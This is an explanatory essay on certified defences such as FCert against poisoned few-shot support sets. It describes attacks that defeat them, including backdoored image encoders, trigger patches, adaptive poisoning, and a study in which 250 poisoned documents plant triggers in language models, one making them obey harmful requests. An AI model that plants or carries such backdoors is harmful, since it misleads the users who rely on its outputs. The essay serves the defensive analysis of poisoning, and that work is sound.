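One poisoned class can harm many users. Tan and colleagues found that a poisoned set of five photographs kept causing errors in new tasks with new test inputs, whatever the other classes were. Adding the same pixel changes to different photographs of the class worked less reliably. Someone who posts a poisoned set of "finch" pictures could therefore affect everyone who downloads the whole set.

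The certificate can apply when one or two of the five samples in a class are altered, but the detector then has fewer altered samples to find. When all five are altered, the certificate is void, and this is where the detector did best. Tan and colleagues didn't test three or four altered samples, but they assume detection would fall between their results for one and five. They tested one altered sample on only one of their three classifiers.

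Using both the certificate and the detector would therefore close part of the gap, but there would be no proof for the part the detector covers. Some attacks would still get past both. If someone puts three unedited robin photographs among the five finches, the certificate is void, and the detector has nothing to detect because the pictures contain no fragile pattern. A bird club would probably notice the robins, but users sorting medical scans or malware might not notice a similar substitution.

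### Does a filter preserve the proof?

Filtering the support set before running FCert can break FCert's proof, because the proof relies on each altered sample changing only one distance.

In the toy example, the encoder maps a test image of a dog to 4.4. The dog class scores 2.4 and the cat class 3.6, and FCert certifies the answer "dog" against any one altered sample. But if the user first applies the filter that discards samples more than 2.2 from the median of their class, an attacker can change the answer to "cat" by moving the cat at 9 to 4.85. As in the earlier example with ProtoNet, the filter keeps the altered cat and discards the clean one at 10. The remaining cats are 0.45, 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6 from the test input, so the cat class scores 2.1 after FCert trims one distance at each end. Without the filter, the cat class would score 2.6 and the answer would still be "dog".

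The proof still holds if the filter processes each sample independently, because the user can then treat the filter as part of the encoder. An autoencoder that reconstructs each image separately meets this condition, provided the user trained it on trusted images. FCert requires a fixed number of distances per class, so the filter can't simply discard samples. The user could instead give each rejected sample a fixed, large distance.

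Another option is to run a detector alongside FCert, pass the support set to FCert unchanged, and withhold the answer if the detector raises an alarm. Any answer the user gets keeps its certificate. However, an attacker who can set off the alarm with one altered picture can stop the classifier from answering, and the certificate doesn't rule that out.

A fixed filter can strengthen a guarantee. If the filter measures distance from trusted centres, the earlier inequality for ProtoNet still holds when T equals K, so a prediction can survive even if the attacker replaces an entire class. This doesn't contradict the half-of-a-class limit, because the trusted centres are extra information that the attacker can't replace.

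### A sabotaged encoder

FCert's proof works for any fixed encoder, including one that an attacker has sabotaged. In that case, it proves only that the poisoned support set gives the same answer as the clean one would with the same sabotaged encoder. If that encoder places every photograph with a small yellow sticker among the finches, a stickered photograph of an owl will be close to all five finches, and FCert may well label it "finch" with a certificate of 2.

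Wang and colleagues exclude this by assuming that a trusted company trained the encoder and that nobody has changed it since. But that company may still have used untrustworthy data. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) pointed out that earlier poisoning attacks usually required getting samples into a curated dataset, which is difficult. They showed that such attacks also work on uncurated data, which is much easier to reach.

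Contrastive learning, the method behind CLIP, trains an encoder to place matching pairs close together and other pairs far apart. An attacker can exploit this by posting varied pictures that all contain the sticker, each with a caption about finches. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), Carlini and Terzis needed to poison less than 0.1% of the training data to make classifiers built on the encoder link a trigger to a chosen label.

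Wang and colleagues reply that targeted poisoning changes the feature vectors of only a few chosen inputs, while they want to guarantee accuracy over many. They add that an untargeted attack would have to corrupt the entire pre-training set. This is a fair defence of average accuracy, but it does little for someone who depends on one of the chosen inputs, and it doesn't address triggers, which an attacker can add to as many inputs as they like.

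Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is a lot, about 400,000 of CLIP's 400 million pairs. More recent evidence from language models suggests that the share may be the wrong measure. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

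The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

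This differs from poisoning a ProtoNet average, where extra clean samples dilute an altered one. A backdoor relies on a trigger that clean data hardly ever contain, so adding clean data does little to weaken it. If image encoders behave the same way, training them on larger datasets won't protect them. But the experiments tested only language models, mostly with a crude attack, so they don't show how many captioned pictures it would take to put a backdoor in CLIP.

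An attacker may also tamper with the encoder without poisoning the training data. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) describes BadEncoder, which changes the encoder's weights directly, and later attacks with triggers that people can't see. Downloading the encoder from its original maker protects against someone else's modified copy, but not against poisoned training data.

Checking a downloaded encoder for poisoning is difficult. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) reports that only a few defences exist for image encoders and that most need the encoder's training data, which users of a downloaded model don't have. One exception, DeDe, learns to reconstruct images from their feature vectors and looks for faulty reconstructions, but it works well only if the user has images similar to the training data. *BackdoorIDS* proposes a detector that needs only the encoder and the test input. All of these defences are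 empirical, so an attacker who knows them may be able to evade them.

A user could reduce the risk by running FCert with three encoders from different makers and accepting an answer only when all three agree and certify it. If one encoder is compromised, any accepted answer is still certified with the other two. The extra runs take little time because FCert is fast. However, encoders trained on the same public web pages may share a backdoor.

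### A trigger in the test input

Even with a sound encoder and a clean support set, an attacker can change the photograph the user wants to classify. In the toy example, the dog at 1 has a certificate of 2. Suppose adding a patch to this picture moves its feature vector to 9, in the middle of the cats. The median distance is then 1 for the cats and 7 for the dogs, so FCert predicts "cat", again with a certificate of 2.

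Both certificates are correct. If $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ the one with the patch, the second certificate proves that

$$M(x'; D) = M(x'; D_p) \quad \text{for every } D_p \in \mathcal{B}(D,2).$$

The certificate doesn't connect $M(x'; D)$ with $M(x; D)$, which is the relationship the user cares about. As with DPA, it does rule out a backdoor planted through the support set, as long as the attacker altered no more samples than the certificate covers.

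Wang and colleagues suggest combining FCert with a certified defence against altered test inputs, and leave this to future work. The smoothed encoder of Pautov and colleagues provides one way to do it. If the attacker changes the test picture by at most $r$, its smoothed feature vector moves by at most $Lr$, so every Euclidean distance to a support sample changes by at most $Lr$. Each of FCert's score limits then changes by at most the same amount. Under a per-class budget, the prediction withstands both kinds of tampering if

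$$\underline{R}^{c}(T) - \overline{R}^{\hat{y}}(T) > 2Lr \quad \text{for every } c \neq \hat{y}.$$

This would work only for faint changes. Smoothed feature vectors are at most 2 apart, so with Lai and colleagues' noise level, $r$ must be below 1.25 even in the best case. The patch in Liu and colleagues' backdoor attack covers 16 by 16 pixels. Changing each of its colour values by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an l2 change of about 8.3. A visible patch therefore needs a different kind of defence.

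### Attackers who watch the classifier learn

The attacker considered so far poisons one support set and then stops. But many systems keep learning from new data, such as users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. An attacker can then watch how the model changes and choose each new poisoned sample accordingly. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first general certificate against such attackers.

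In this setting, the model receives one sample at a time and updates its parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. Each sample comes from the attacker with fixed probability $\epsilon$. The attacker knows the model's whole history and can choose any point $z$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{A}$. The proof accounts for an outlier filter by restricting $\mathcal{A}$ to points that the filter would accept.

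Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the harm when the model has parameters $\theta$, for example its average loss on clean data. For any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, Bose and colleagues prove that

$$\text{long-run average harm} \;\le\; \sup_{\theta,\; z\in\mathcal{A}} \Big\{ \ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big] - \lambda(\theta) \Big\}.$$

They prove it using linear programming, but there is a simpler argument. If $B$ is the right-hand side, the harm at each step is at most $B$ plus the expected fall in $\lambda$. Over many steps, these falls add up to the difference between the first and last values of $\lambda$. As long as $\lambda$ stays bounded, this difference becomes negligible when divided by the number of steps, so the long-run average harm can't exceed $B$, however the attacker responds to the model. Each choice of $\lambda$ gives a valid limit, and the user looks for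 the lowest. Bose and colleagues restrict the search to quadratic functions, which makes the problem manageable for simple models.

Researchers tested linear classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, with 1% to 5% of the samples poisoned. They chose the learning rate and the penalty on large weights using the certificates for other pairs of classes. Three kinds of attack always did less harm than the certificate allowed. They also certified a linear model that uses features from a pre-trained language model to predict how helpful people will find a chatbot's response. Both the certificates and the attacks showed that poorly chosen settings left that model vulnerable.

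Bose and colleagues report an experiment in estimating an average, where adding carefully shaped random noise to each update greatly reduced the error under attack. But for this update rule, the worst-case error is a convex function of the current estimate, and zero-mean noise can't lower the expected value of a convex function. The improvement therefore probably depends on how the simulated attacker behaved.

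These certificates limit average loss over a long period, so they can't guarantee that a particular prediction is safe. FCert's certificate can guarantee this, even if the attacker watches the classifier, because it covers every support set within T alterations. But the number of samples the attacker has altered can grow over time. Suppose the bird club replaces one photograph of each species every month, and the attacker supplies the new finch photograph each time. After three months, most of the finch photographs are the attacker's, and no certificate applies to them.

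The club would have a similar problem if it added photographs that the classifier itself had labelled. If the classifier labelled a robin as a finch early on, that mistake could lead to others. Each mislabelled photograph counts towards T, even though the attacker never touched it.

### Choosing T

Before looking at the certificates, a user has to choose T, the number of altered samples to allow for, based on what they know about how the data was collected. Choosing T to match the certificates would be a mistake, since a large certificate doesn't make a large attack any less likely.

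FCert can certify at most two altered samples per class when each class has five samples, and at most four when each has ten. The table gives the probability that at least one class in a 5-way task exceeds this limit, assuming that each sample has the same independent chance of being poisoned, as in the setting of Bose and colleagues.

| Chance that each sample is poisoned | 5 samples per class | 10 samples per class |
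|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 25.8% | 15.4% |

These figures overstate the protection the certificate gives, because many predictions have a certificate below the maximum. The assumption of independence is also optimistic. If all five finch photographs come from one account, the attacker has altered either none of them or as many as they like. An attacker may also push their own pictures to the top of the search results, which would make their share of the support set much larger than their share of the pictures online.

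Counting contributors makes more sense than counting samples. If the club accepts only one photograph of each species from any contributor, an attacker with two accounts can supply at most two photographs in any class. T is then 2 under a per-class budget, and FCert can sometimes certify a prediction for that T with five samples per class. If the attacker could easily open a third account, T would be 3, and the club would need at least seven photographs of each species, each from a different contributor. If the attacker could open unlimited accounts, the rule would not limit T, and the club would have to check who its contributors are or take the photographs itself.
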